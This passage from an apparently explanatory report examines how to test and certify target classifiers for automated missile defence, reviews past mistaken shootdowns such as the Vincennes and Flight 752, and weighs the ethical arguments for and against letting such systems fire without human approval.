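An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act on a computer user's behalf, notes that a limit on errors per action does not limit the total number of errors. At this rate, there is about an even chance that at least one of the 700 harmless objects in the attack on the port is labelled hostile. At step 4, the risk continues indefinitely. With 100 harmless tracks a day, keeping false hostile labels to an average of one in ten years would require an error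 rate of 1 in 365,000. Showing that the system meets that rate would take about 1.1 million error-free trials, or 30 years of observing the port's traffic.

### Why many trials may prove little

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a test report lists 3,000 error-free classifications, but they come from 30 flights with 100 radar updates each. If the classification stays the same throughout each flight, the testers have only 30 independent trials, which show that the error rate is below about 10%.

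Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, ran into this problem with software that detects cars from laser scans. They set a threshold for rejecting doubtful detections in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it still kept wrong detections within a limit in another, such as rain. Counting every frame as a separate trial, they found that some thresholds failed in rain and at long range. But frames from the same recording are not independent, so each continuous recording should count as one trial. Counted that way, neither of their two datasets was large enough to show that any threshold met its limit.

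The mix of trials matters as much as their number. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses mostly cat pictures measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses mostly dog pictures measures 86%. The real mix of cats and dogs in Germany gives 90.7%. An average can also hide poor performance on one group. Wiesbrock describes a train system that meets its overall limit for failing to see people on the track but misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows. For the port battery, such a group might be small aircraft with faulty transponders, which could be too rare to affect the average and still account for most of the wrong engagements.

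A good record at step 2 isn't enough to justify step 3 either. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that error-free runs under human review measure the failure rate with review, while whoever grants autonomy needs to know the rate without it. If operators at the port stopped every mistaken shot for a year, the engagement record would be perfect even if the classifier were poor. The battery should therefore record the machine's label before the operator corrects it.

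Simulation lets testers study attacks that nobody could stage safely, but the results are only as reliable as the simulated radar returns, timing and enemy behaviour. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that machine-learning systems can react to features of the data that seem irrelevant to people, so a simulation can look realistic and still give misleading results. It also notes that small changes in input can cause sudden large changes in output. Testers therefore cannot safely assume that a system that works at two speeds also works at the speeds between them.

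### What recent tests establish

In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, found large gaps in the evidence on US missile defences. According to the chapter *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the system that protects the US homeland has shown that it can stop a small number of long-range missiles using "simple countermeasures". Tests have included too little variety in countermeasures, electronic attack and the number of missiles arriving together. Enemies develop new threats faster than the Missile Defense Agency builds targets and computer models to represent them. Patriot still has no independently accredited model for these tests. The agency has also stopped funding a detailed simulation of the whole system, and DOT&E considers a full assessment impossible without that simulation.

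Combat also provides evidence, and DOT&E considers the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real engagements highly valuable for improving software and planning tests. But DOT&E does not have the Army data it needs to assess how well Patriot has performed in Ukraine. The unclassified chapter does not report how often any of these systems labels harmless aircraft hostile, and a fuller assessment is classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a fielded system meets even the 1-in-1,000 standard.

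A system that learns from examples also needs suitable ones. In Forecast International's *The AI Challenge*, industry analysts doubt that enough relevant data exists to train software to identify missiles for the US Golden Dome programme. Developers can generate synthetic data instead, but the analysts call this a gamble because software trained on it tends to fail in situations its designers did not foresee. They advise against relying on the AI's output alone.

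*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues that technology readiness levels, the scale defence planners usually use to measure a technology's maturity, were meant mainly for hardware and give an incomplete picture of whether an AI system is ready. A target classifier can be fully integrated into a working missile battery and still have an unknown error rate over a busy port.

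### Decoys, spoofing and unfamiliar conditions

The statistics so far describe objects that arrive more or less at random, but an enemy looks for objects that the classifier gets wrong. If the software misses one missile in 100 because that missile flies an unusual path, an attacker who discovers the path can send every missile along it. The 99% catch rate is then almost useless for predicting how many missiles the system will catch in the next attack.

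Decoys imitate a threat so that the defender wastes interceptors. Spoofing means sending false signals, such as a transponder reply that makes a missile look like an airliner. If the port battery responds to decoys by raising its threshold, real missiles are more likely to get through. If it responds to spoofing by giving transponder replies less weight, airliners lose some of their protection. Testers should therefore measure both errors after each change, instead of checking only that the latest trick no longer works.

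The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which explicitly covers missile defence, requires tests against evasion (inputs that fool a trained system) and data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test it). Testers must also keep their data separate from the developers' data and include unfamiliar examples. The separation stops developers from tuning the software to the test, but testers still have to guess what an enemy will try.

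Conditions can change without any hostile action. In Patel and Jung's frame-by-frame results, a threshold chosen in clear weather no longer kept wrong detections within the limit in rain, although a standard measure of how well the software separates right detections from wrong ones had not fallen. Some thresholds met the limit after conditions changed, but they also rejected most of the correct detections. A missile defence classifier that behaved this way would avoid wrong engagements mainly by rejecting detections, including most detections of real missiles.

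### When several sensors make the same mistake

A second sensor helps most when its errors have different causes from the first sensor's. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 1 in 1,000 harmless objects as hostile. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel 1 harmless object in a million. If a tenth of each classifier's errors come from a shared cause, such as an outdated map of the air route, both will mislabel at least 1 in 10,000, or 100 times as many.

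Weather can be such a cause. Wiesbrock uses the example of lightning and storms, which can occur separately but often arrive together and then do more damage. Risk models that treat them as independent underestimate the danger. At the port, one thunderstorm could push an airliner off its route and clutter the returns of two radars at the same time.

Networks can also make one battery's identification of an aircraft look like several, because a merged track keeps whatever identification another battery gave it. A track that arrives ten seconds late may look like a second aircraft, because an airliner flying at 250 metres per second moves 2.5 km in that time. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists late data from other units among the things that make integration harder, and warns that parts which work well separately may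 fail together. Testers have to test the connected network as well as each radar, and record where each identification came from.

### Software updates and systems that keep learning

An error-free trial is evidence only for the version of the software that was tested. The Missile Defense Agency has been updating the software of THAAD, a US system against ballistic missiles, in response to recent combat, and DOT&E wants those updates operationally tested. Delaying an update leaves crews exposed to a known weakness, but releasing it quickly gives them software with an uncertain error rate. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) notes that restarting certification after every patch cannot keep up with weekly updates.

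Replaying old recordings would shorten the testing of an update. Testers would run the new version on every track the old one classified, examine each changed label, and focus new trials on the kinds of object affected. They would still need new data, because an update may work on the recordings and fail on something they don't contain.

Most classifiers stay fixed between updates, but some continue to learn while in use. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes test results for such a system as only a "snapshot". It warns of gradual drift and of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new lessons replace nearly all of the original training. Performance in rare but important situations is especially at risk. A classifier at the port might see 36,000 airliners and no missiles in a year, and get steadily better at recognising airliners while losing the ability to recognise an attack.

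Ayeza Areej points out in *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security Newswire) that adversaries can also distort what a learning weapon observes and create weaknesses in how it adapts. Someone might fly harmless drones past the port every night until the classifier treats that path as normal, then send armed ones. Areej argues that certification means less for a weapon that keeps changing afterwards. The article is commentary and describes no weapon that has failed in this way, but the guidebook's account of drift supports the argument.

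The safest arrangement is to let a copy of the software learn away from the battery while the version in use stays fixed. Testers can then examine the copy as they would any other update. The battery will adapt more slowly to a new kind of drone, but the commander will know that the test results apply to the version in use.

### When to retest or go back a step

DoD Manual 5000.101 requires programme managers to decide which events after fielding will trigger new tests. It also asks test organisations to support ways to revert to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem. The choice of triggers depends on the programme. The port battery could use these:

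| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Any wrong engagement | Stop automatic fire at once and investigate |
| Four or more false hostile labels in 1,000 harmless tracks | Return to step 1 and retest the classifier |
| Threats fall below about 1 in 100 tracks | Switch automatic fire off and return to step 2 |
| New software, sensor or data link | Stay at step 2 until the changed system passes its tests |
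| Objects, weather or jamming unlike the test data | Return to step 1 for the affected tracks |
| Signs of spoofing or poisoned data | Disconnect the suspect source and return to step 1 |

The threshold is four because, at the target rate of 1 in 1,000, four or more false labels in 1,000 harmless tracks would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. With a count every ten days, a sound system would fail by chance less than once a year on average. But the test is slow to find moderate problems. If the error rate doubled, it would take about 70 days on average for a count to reach four, so the unit should also compare incoming data with the test data, as the Department of Defense's AI guidebook recommends for detecting drift.

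Test evidence can expire without any of these events. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and finds that common methods assume a stable system. It proposes stating in advance when test evidence expires and naming someone to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. The paper studies AI agents that plan and use tools, but its proposal also suits conventional classifiers.

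When the classifier's reliability is in doubt, the unit should return to step 1 rather than step 2, because at step 2 the operator would still see the classifier's labels. But the port's crew has no time to classify missiles flying at 750 metres per second and approve firing at them, so step 1 leaves the port almost undefended against them. An earlier software version with a known error rate may then be the better choice, if the unit has kept it ready and it doesn't have the same fault.

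## Past shootdowns and false alarms

Most test figures for fielded systems are secret, so the best public evidence on mistaken engagements comes from official investigations of real cases. Investigators have examined five shootdowns closely. A person decided to fire in four of them, and the system's data were correct in the deadliest one.

### The USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655 (1988)

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the system's recordings. They show the aircraft climbing steadily inside an established air route and transmitting a Mode III code, the kind that civil transponders use.

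The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. This belief began when an operator queried the aircraft's transponder using a device that receives replies from only one area at a time. The operator has to move this area to follow the aircraft, but left it for almost 90 seconds near Bandar Abbas, the joint civil and military airport from which the airliner had taken off. The device picked up a military code once, probably from an aircraft on the ground there, and the operator announced an F-14.

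When the airliner was about 28 km away, another crew member began reporting over the voice circuit that it was descending, although their own console showed it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him, which also showed the correct altitude. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

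People classified the track and the captain turned the firing key, so this was an engagement at step 1. The admiral commanding the US task force had also approved it, on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. This second approval gave little protection because the admiral had no usable live data link and had to rely on the *Vincennes*'s reports. The ship repeatedly sent warnings on the distress frequencies, but the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor them.

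The captain knew about the aircraft for roughly 3 minutes 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and spent most of that time directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. General Crist, the regional commander, estimated that the captain effectively had less than a minute to decide.

Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew, once convinced they were facing an F-14, had unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit that belief. Crist thought the last false altitude report might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, since the aircraft was closing on the ship, had not answered any warning and was already labelled "unidentified assumed hostile".

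If Crowe was right, correcting both errors might not have saved the airliner. An operator had labelled the aircraft "assumed hostile" under a standing rule as soon as it crossed the coast. The crew then needed proof that it was harmless, and they could have learned little in four minutes that would have counted.

The investigation also corrects the account by Kahn and colleagues, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people still had to. The crew overrode correct data on height and transponder code, but Aegis had given them no correct identification to reject.

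Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist nevertheless sent the air-defence adviser a non-punitive letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense ordered withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe held Iran principally responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims but did not accept legal liability. By then, relatives had sued the makers of Aegis and lost.

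### Patriot and two allied jets (2003)

In the Patriot cases, the machine misclassified its target. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had wrongly identified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew therefore thought they were the target.

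Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules and that no single cause was to blame. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working normally. The battery was also in what the British inquiry called "autonomous" operation. The term referred to working apart from its battalion, not to automatic fire. The battery therefore lacked the wider air picture that might have shown a friendly jet on its way home.

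The findings suggest that a person approved the shot, since they describe the crew deciding to fire. The British board found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

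Eleven days later, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary explained neither the misidentification nor the breach. Hawley's account partly explains what happened. An officer ordered the launchers to ready status, and a battery in automatic mode fired. This is the only one of the five shootdowns in which no person chose to shoot.

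Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings. A spokeswoman said that the commander had asked for a review of the findings, but that she did not know its outcome (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). White's father, an Air Force veteran, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined both incidents. It judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and almost certainly stopped them all. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The committee considered Patriot's "largely automatic" operating method suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

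Those figures are a real example of the base-rate problem. Fewer than 1 in 4,000 of the flights over the battlefield was a threatening missile, far below the 1 in 100 at which the port battery's commander could switch on automatic fire. On the same flights, the port's hypothetical classifier, with its false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, would have labelled about 41 friendly sorties hostile along with the nine missiles. Patriot made far fewer errors per flight, but 2 of the 11 objects that the committee counts as engaged were friendly.

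The military form of the friend-or-foe query performed "very poorly" in Iraq, and the committee was puzzled that nobody had fixed it after years of poor results in exercises. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing had already acknowledged the problem and recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding isolated batteries. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. More control would probably have helped White, but the crew that shot down the Tornado already had it and lacked a reason to doubt the label.

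### Ukraine International Airlines 752 (2020)

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had not closed its airspace to civil flights.

The final report from Iran's civil aviation authority, published in March 2021, traced the error to a mobile launcher that its crew had moved and failed to realign with north. The radar detected an airliner climbing away from the airport and measured its position relative to the launcher. But the launcher's bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, so the airliner appeared to be approaching Tehran from another direction.

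The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The unit's procedures prohibited firing without an answer. The operator classified the aircraft as a threat and fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting it, then launched a second missile.

The rules required both the operator and a higher command to approve this shot. Nothing in the launcher enforced the second approval, so when the link failed, the operator decided alone, with a false picture of the situation. A launcher that stayed locked until the centre replied would have saved the airliner, but it would also have left the unit unable to defend itself against a real attack that began by cutting its communications.

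In June 2021 a Canadian government forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown. It blamed recklessness and incompetence at higher levels as well as the operator's mistakes, and criticised Iran for focusing on the operator. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced ten military personnel to prison, giving the launcher's commander the longest term. Iran offered $150,000 for each victim. Canada, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

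### The USS *Gettysburg* (2024)

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* was escorting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea during a drone and cruise missile attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. The cruiser fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Nobody died or suffered a major injury. Those on board the cruiser had mistaken the jet it hit, a refuelling aircraft, for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

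Faulty equipment made this mistake more likely. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average and its secure communications often dropped out. But in its statement in Janes, the Navy cited too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people who challenge a mistaken decision. It did not blame any single hardware fault.

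A person approved the shots. Task & Purpose reported that investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. That verdict is much harsher than the one on the captain of the *Vincennes*, and time pressure does not seem to explain everything that went wrong. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes a radio call to "stop shooting at us" and says almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order.

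The Navy released its findings in December 2025 and said it had taken "appropriate accountability actions" but gave no details, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The captain had left the command in January 2025, but that alone does not show that the Navy punished him.

### The Soviet false alarm (1983)

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm to his superiors as a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

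The Soviet system in Petrov's case was a warning system with no weapon, so it had no firing mode. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He had only minutes to decide, but missiles from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive. Soviet ground radars would have detected them on the way, and the radars detected nothing. Petrov also distrusted the new system and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only the five missiles it reported.

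The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, and it became public only in the 1990s, largely through Petrov and a retired general. The evidence for it is therefore thinner than for the shootdowns. By Petrov's account, his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not filling in the log.

Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people who ask for a human in the loop imagine someone like Petrov. That is a lot to ask of an operator, because Petrov had to guess that the alarm was false before the radars could confirm it. If the five reported missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have deprived his country of several minutes of warning.

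### Two incidents from the 2026 Iran war

US Central Command announced in March 2026 that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack. All six crew members ejected safely. The cause was still under investigation, so the announcement is not evidence that a classifier, an operator or a radio was at fault.

Later that spring, false intelligence nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN broke the story in September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo and got the false answer that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format this as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials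 found the error on closer review, according to Ynet's summary of CNN's account, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

CNN relied on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the sources also said similar errors had occurred before and that the US military has no joint standard for catching them.

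The machine's role resembles step 2, although no missile defence system was involved. Software classified an object, and people prepared to act on the result. The standard format hid how weak the evidence was, as a bare "hostile" label on a console does. Commanders had time to go back to the source, but a Patriot crew with one minute does not have time to do that.

### Where the errors came from

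| Case | Was the machine's picture right? | What people got wrong | What failed in identification or communication | Who decided to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Yes | Announced an F-14 and misreported its height | A stray military code; unanswered radio warnings | Captain |
| Tornado | No, it showed an anti-radiation missile | Trusted the label and fired early | Jet's transponder; battery's link to its battalion | Crew |
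| F/A-18 | No, it showed a ballistic missile | Readied the launchers in automatic mode | Unreliable military friend-or-foe queries | The system |
| Flight 752 | No, the bearings were wrong | Misaligned the launcher and fired without permission | Link to the coordination centre | Operator |
| *Gettysburg* | Unclear | Took a friendly jet for a cruise missile | Identification systems and secure links | Captain |
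| 1983 alarm | No, it showed five missiles | Nothing that affected the outcome | None known | Nobody fired |

Better classification software would have helped most in the two Patriot cases. It would not have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, who already had the right data, and it would probably have helped little with Flight 752, because the software would have been using the wrong bearings. The remedy there was to check the launcher's alignment before it went on duty.

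Failures of identification or communication contributed to all five shootdowns. Relying on a second source to catch a misidentification is therefore risky, because that source is often what has failed. A missing transponder reply is ambiguous, because neither a hostile missile nor a friendly jet with a blown fuse sends one. The US crew that fired on the Tornado after getting no reply was following its procedures.

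The frigate *Sides*, about 33 km from the *Vincennes*, was tracking the same Airbus at the same moment, which makes comparing the two ships close to a controlled test. The captain of the *Sides* had heard the report of an F-14 but judged the aircraft no threat to his ship because it would pass at a distance, was emitting no fighter radar signals, and was behaving like earlier flights. Some of his crew thought it was a civil flight. The two crews' situations differed, since the *Sides* was not fighting a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Still, the comparison shows that a human check on the same track can succeed or fail depending on what else the crew is doing.

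### What the cases say about human approval

Four of the five shootdowns had a person's approval, so requiring approval does not prevent wrong engagements. Nobody has published how much time air defence units spend in automatic mode and how much in modes that require approval, so we cannot conclude from these five cases that approval is worthless or that automatic fire is safer.

Four of these five accidents happened in modes that need human approval and one happened under automatic fire, but the relative risk depends on how much time missile defence systems spend in each mode. If they spend 95% of their time in modes that need approval, automatic fire is almost five times as dangerous per hour. If they spend half their time in each, the modes that need approval are four times as dangerous. With so few cases, either result could also be chance. The five are not a full list of known shootdowns,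 and four of them were by the United States, which publishes more of its investigations than most countries do.

The cases are also all failures, apart from the one in 1983. The *Vincennes* investigation is a rare record of checks that worked. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and two airliners, and shot none of them down. These encounters show that crews held fire many times, but not how many airliners a fully automatic system would have hit.

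The list also omits missed threats. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the US frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the crew had failed to defend the ship. The Navy then gave its captains clearer authority to fire first, and Fogarty listed the attack among the reasons for the decision to fire made aboard the *Vincennes* a year later. A rule based only on the five shootdowns would favour holding fire, the opposite bias to a rule based only on the *Stark*.

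The investigations help identify which safeguard was missing in each case. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed a rule requiring them to wait while the track developed, and the captain of the *Vincennes* needed the altitude on the screen he was watching. The launcher that shot down Flight 752 needed a lock that held when the radio failed. In White's case, requiring approval for each shot might well have been enough, because the officer who readied the launchers had not meant to fire.

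## Ethical arguments for and against supervised autonomy

Requiring a person to approve each shot might have saved Lieutenant White. But in a large attack, the same rule can leave the defenders no time to fire at most of the incoming missiles, and people at the port may die. The ethical dispute is over which of these risks a commander may impose, and on whom.

### The duty to protect people under attack

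The main moral case for automatic fire goes like this:

1. A commander has a duty to protect people under attack.
2. In some attacks, a person's approval would come too late to stop the missiles.
3. In those attacks, the commander should let the system fire without it.

Whether approval would come too late depends on the attack. The port's supervisor has time to review a single object at 250 metres per second, but not a missile at 750. The argument therefore supports automatic fire against the fast missile or a large attack, but not against a single slower object. It no longer applies once the attack ends, so it supports step 3 much more strongly than step 4.

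A government can cause the shortage of time that it uses to justify automatic fire. A longer-range radar or a second operator could let the crew at the port review more targets before firing. If the government could have paid for these and chose not to, the crew may still be right to use automatic fire, but the government bears part of the blame if the battery hits an airliner.

The duty to protect has limits too. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that authorised the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. According to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the state may protect people only by constitutional means, which exclude killing innocent passengers. The duty to protect people at the port therefore does not settle whether the battery may endanger people in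 the air.

### Whether fewer errors are enough

Another argument for automatic fire is that we should prefer a machine if it makes fewer errors than people do. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, attributes the best-known version to the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin argues that a machine feels no fear or anger, combines information faster than a person, and can put itself at greater risk to be surer of its target.

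The *Vincennes* case does not show that a machine would have classified the aircraft better than the crew did. The crew misread an altitude that the ship's Aegis system had right, which seems to support Arkin, but Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. For today's systems, the error rates that could settle the matter are mostly secret. Comparing only the present crew with the machine alone is also too narrow, because a commander can choose a better-trained crew with better displays. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Enemark objects that advocates measure machines against people's poor record and ignore how much people could improve. The standard for machines would also fall if crews got worse.

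Even if the machine makes fewer errors than a human crew, its errors may kill more people. Suppose that over a long war a crew would shoot down one airliner and miss 20 attack drones, while the machine would shoot down two airliners and miss five drones. If each airliner carries 150 people and each missed drone kills five, the crew's 21 errors would kill 250 people and the machine's seven would kill 325.

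Counting deaths instead of errors fixes that problem, but it ignores who dies. A setting that saved 200 people at the port and killed 150 more airline passengers would reduce total deaths by 50, yet the passengers gain nothing from the port's defences. Sparrow points out that preferring whatever does better than humans relies on a controversial moral view that judges actions by their consequences, and argues that a version based on consent ultimately relies on it too. It is hard to see what the passengers would have consented to. The German judges considered a similar idea, that people who board an aircraft presumably agree to let it be shot down if someone hijacks it, and called it an "unrealistic fiction".

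A shared software fault can also cause many errors at once. Suppose twenty batteries each track a different airliner during the same storm, and each crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing at it. If the crews err independently, they will shoot down 0.02 airliners on average, and the chance of losing two or more is about 1 in 5,000. Now suppose software halves the risk to 1 in 2,000, but all twenty batteries run the same faulty version. The average loss falls to 0.01 airliners, but there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that all twenty batteries fire, which would kill 3,000 people if each airliner carried 150.

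Some people would accept that risk for the lower average and others would not. Identical software is also a practical reason for caution, because it may make the same mistake everywhere before anyone can react, whereas crews can learn from another crew's mistake in time to avoid it. But a single update can fix the software in all twenty batteries afterwards.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill

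The dignity argument holds that killing a person is compatible with respect for that person only if someone considers the life at stake and chooses to end it. On this view, nobody does this when a machine selects the target and fires, so the killing is wrong even if the machine is accurate and the target is legitimate. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, draws on humanitarian work in Nigeria and on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Owuamanam writes that someone may have authorised the weapon, but at the moment of death no one "holds that death in conscience and chooses it".

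One reply is that somebody does choose. An artillery officer who shells a position on a map kills people without considering them individually, and a commander who switches on automatic fire may be doing much the same. Sparrow, who defends a version of the dignity argument, accepts that its strongest form works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the commander uses the robot to kill, whether the method is disrespectful depends largely on convention, though Sparrow thinks such conventions still matter enough to justify a ban. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* finds it unclear whether autonomous weapons violate dignity any more than other weapons do, particularly if they kill more precisely.

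The dignity argument hardly applies to intercepting an unmanned missile, because the machine is destroying an object. The German court accepted that shooting down a pilotless aircraft is compatible with human dignity, and it struck down that part of the law only because the federal government had no power to pass it. Owuamanam wants to prohibit systems designed to target people and systems whose effects nobody can reliably predict or control, and to regulate the rest strictly. A predictable interceptor that fires only at missiles would fall under regulation. Such an interceptor also illustrates a difficulty described in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*: opponents have struggled to agree on a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity.

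However, the battery fires at tracks, and a track may turn out to be a crewed aircraft. The implications of the dignity argument then depend on what the commander intended and knew.

If the commander lets the system engage enemy aircraft as well as missiles, people are among the intended targets and the argument applies in full. Patriot and Aegis can both be used this way. Anyone who accepts the argument should restrict automatic fire to tracks that behave like unmanned weapons and require a person to decide whether to fire on the rest.

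If the system mistakes an airliner for a missile, nobody has decided to kill the passengers, and the same is true when a crew makes that mistake. The families' complaint is that someone exposed the passengers to too great a risk. A commander can answer that complaint, at least in principle, with test results and an exemption for the air route.

The hardest case is when the commander knows that innocent people are probably aboard. Under the formula for deciding when to fire, a threat to 100,000 people justifies shooting at an object that is 99% likely to be an airliner. The German court refused to weigh lives in this way. It held that a state that kills passengers to save others treats the passengers as "mere objects" of its rescue operation, even if they would have died anyway. It added that officials deciding in such a situation cannot always have a complete and correct picture of the facts.

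The judgment does not fit missile defence exactly, because it concerned aircraft that certainly had innocent people aboard, and the judges distinguished the case from attacks aimed at destroying the state itself. A crew that fires at an aircraft it mistakes for a missile has not done what the court condemned. But at 99% it becomes hard to call the passengers' deaths a mistake.

### What a person can notice

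A further argument against automatic fire is that designers cannot foresee every situation, while a person can recognise the importance of a fact nobody planned for. Miller (2025), a philosopher who writes on the ethics of lethal force, explains that software cannot do this because it cannot recognise innocence, so its designers have to give it something measurable that usually goes with innocence. At the port, the software checks whether an aircraft keeps to the air route and answers the friend-or-foe query. An airliner that leaves the route in a storm and whose transponder fails would not pass either check, although its passengers are still innocent.

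The captain of the *Sides* judged the Iranian airliner partly by comparing it with earlier flights, and Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Neither thought came from a rule for labelling tracks. Enemark adds that people sometimes show mercy when the rules would let them kill, though this matters only if the target has people aboard.

People do not reliably notice contradictions in the information they receive, however. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised fire at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that people should still make the decision to kill in close ground combat, but that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have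 changed the outcome.

The argument also leaves largely open when the person has to be watching. Someone can see a storm forming an hour before the attack and require approval for every track near the route. Human judgement can be used this way even when the decision window is 3 seconds. This is a good reason to have a supervisor who follows the weather, the civil traffic and the state of the equipment. It is also a reason to prefer step 3 to step 4, because in step 3 a commander has to look at the situation before switching on automatic fire.

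### Is a defensive weapon ethically easier?

Many people who object to autonomous weapons make an exception for missile defence. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, quote the reasons given by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The committee says such systems repeat a small set of actions against military objects, in structured and uncluttered surroundings, from a fixed base or a ship. It also says that the risk to civilians is very low, and that people watch the systems constantly and can shut them down quickly.

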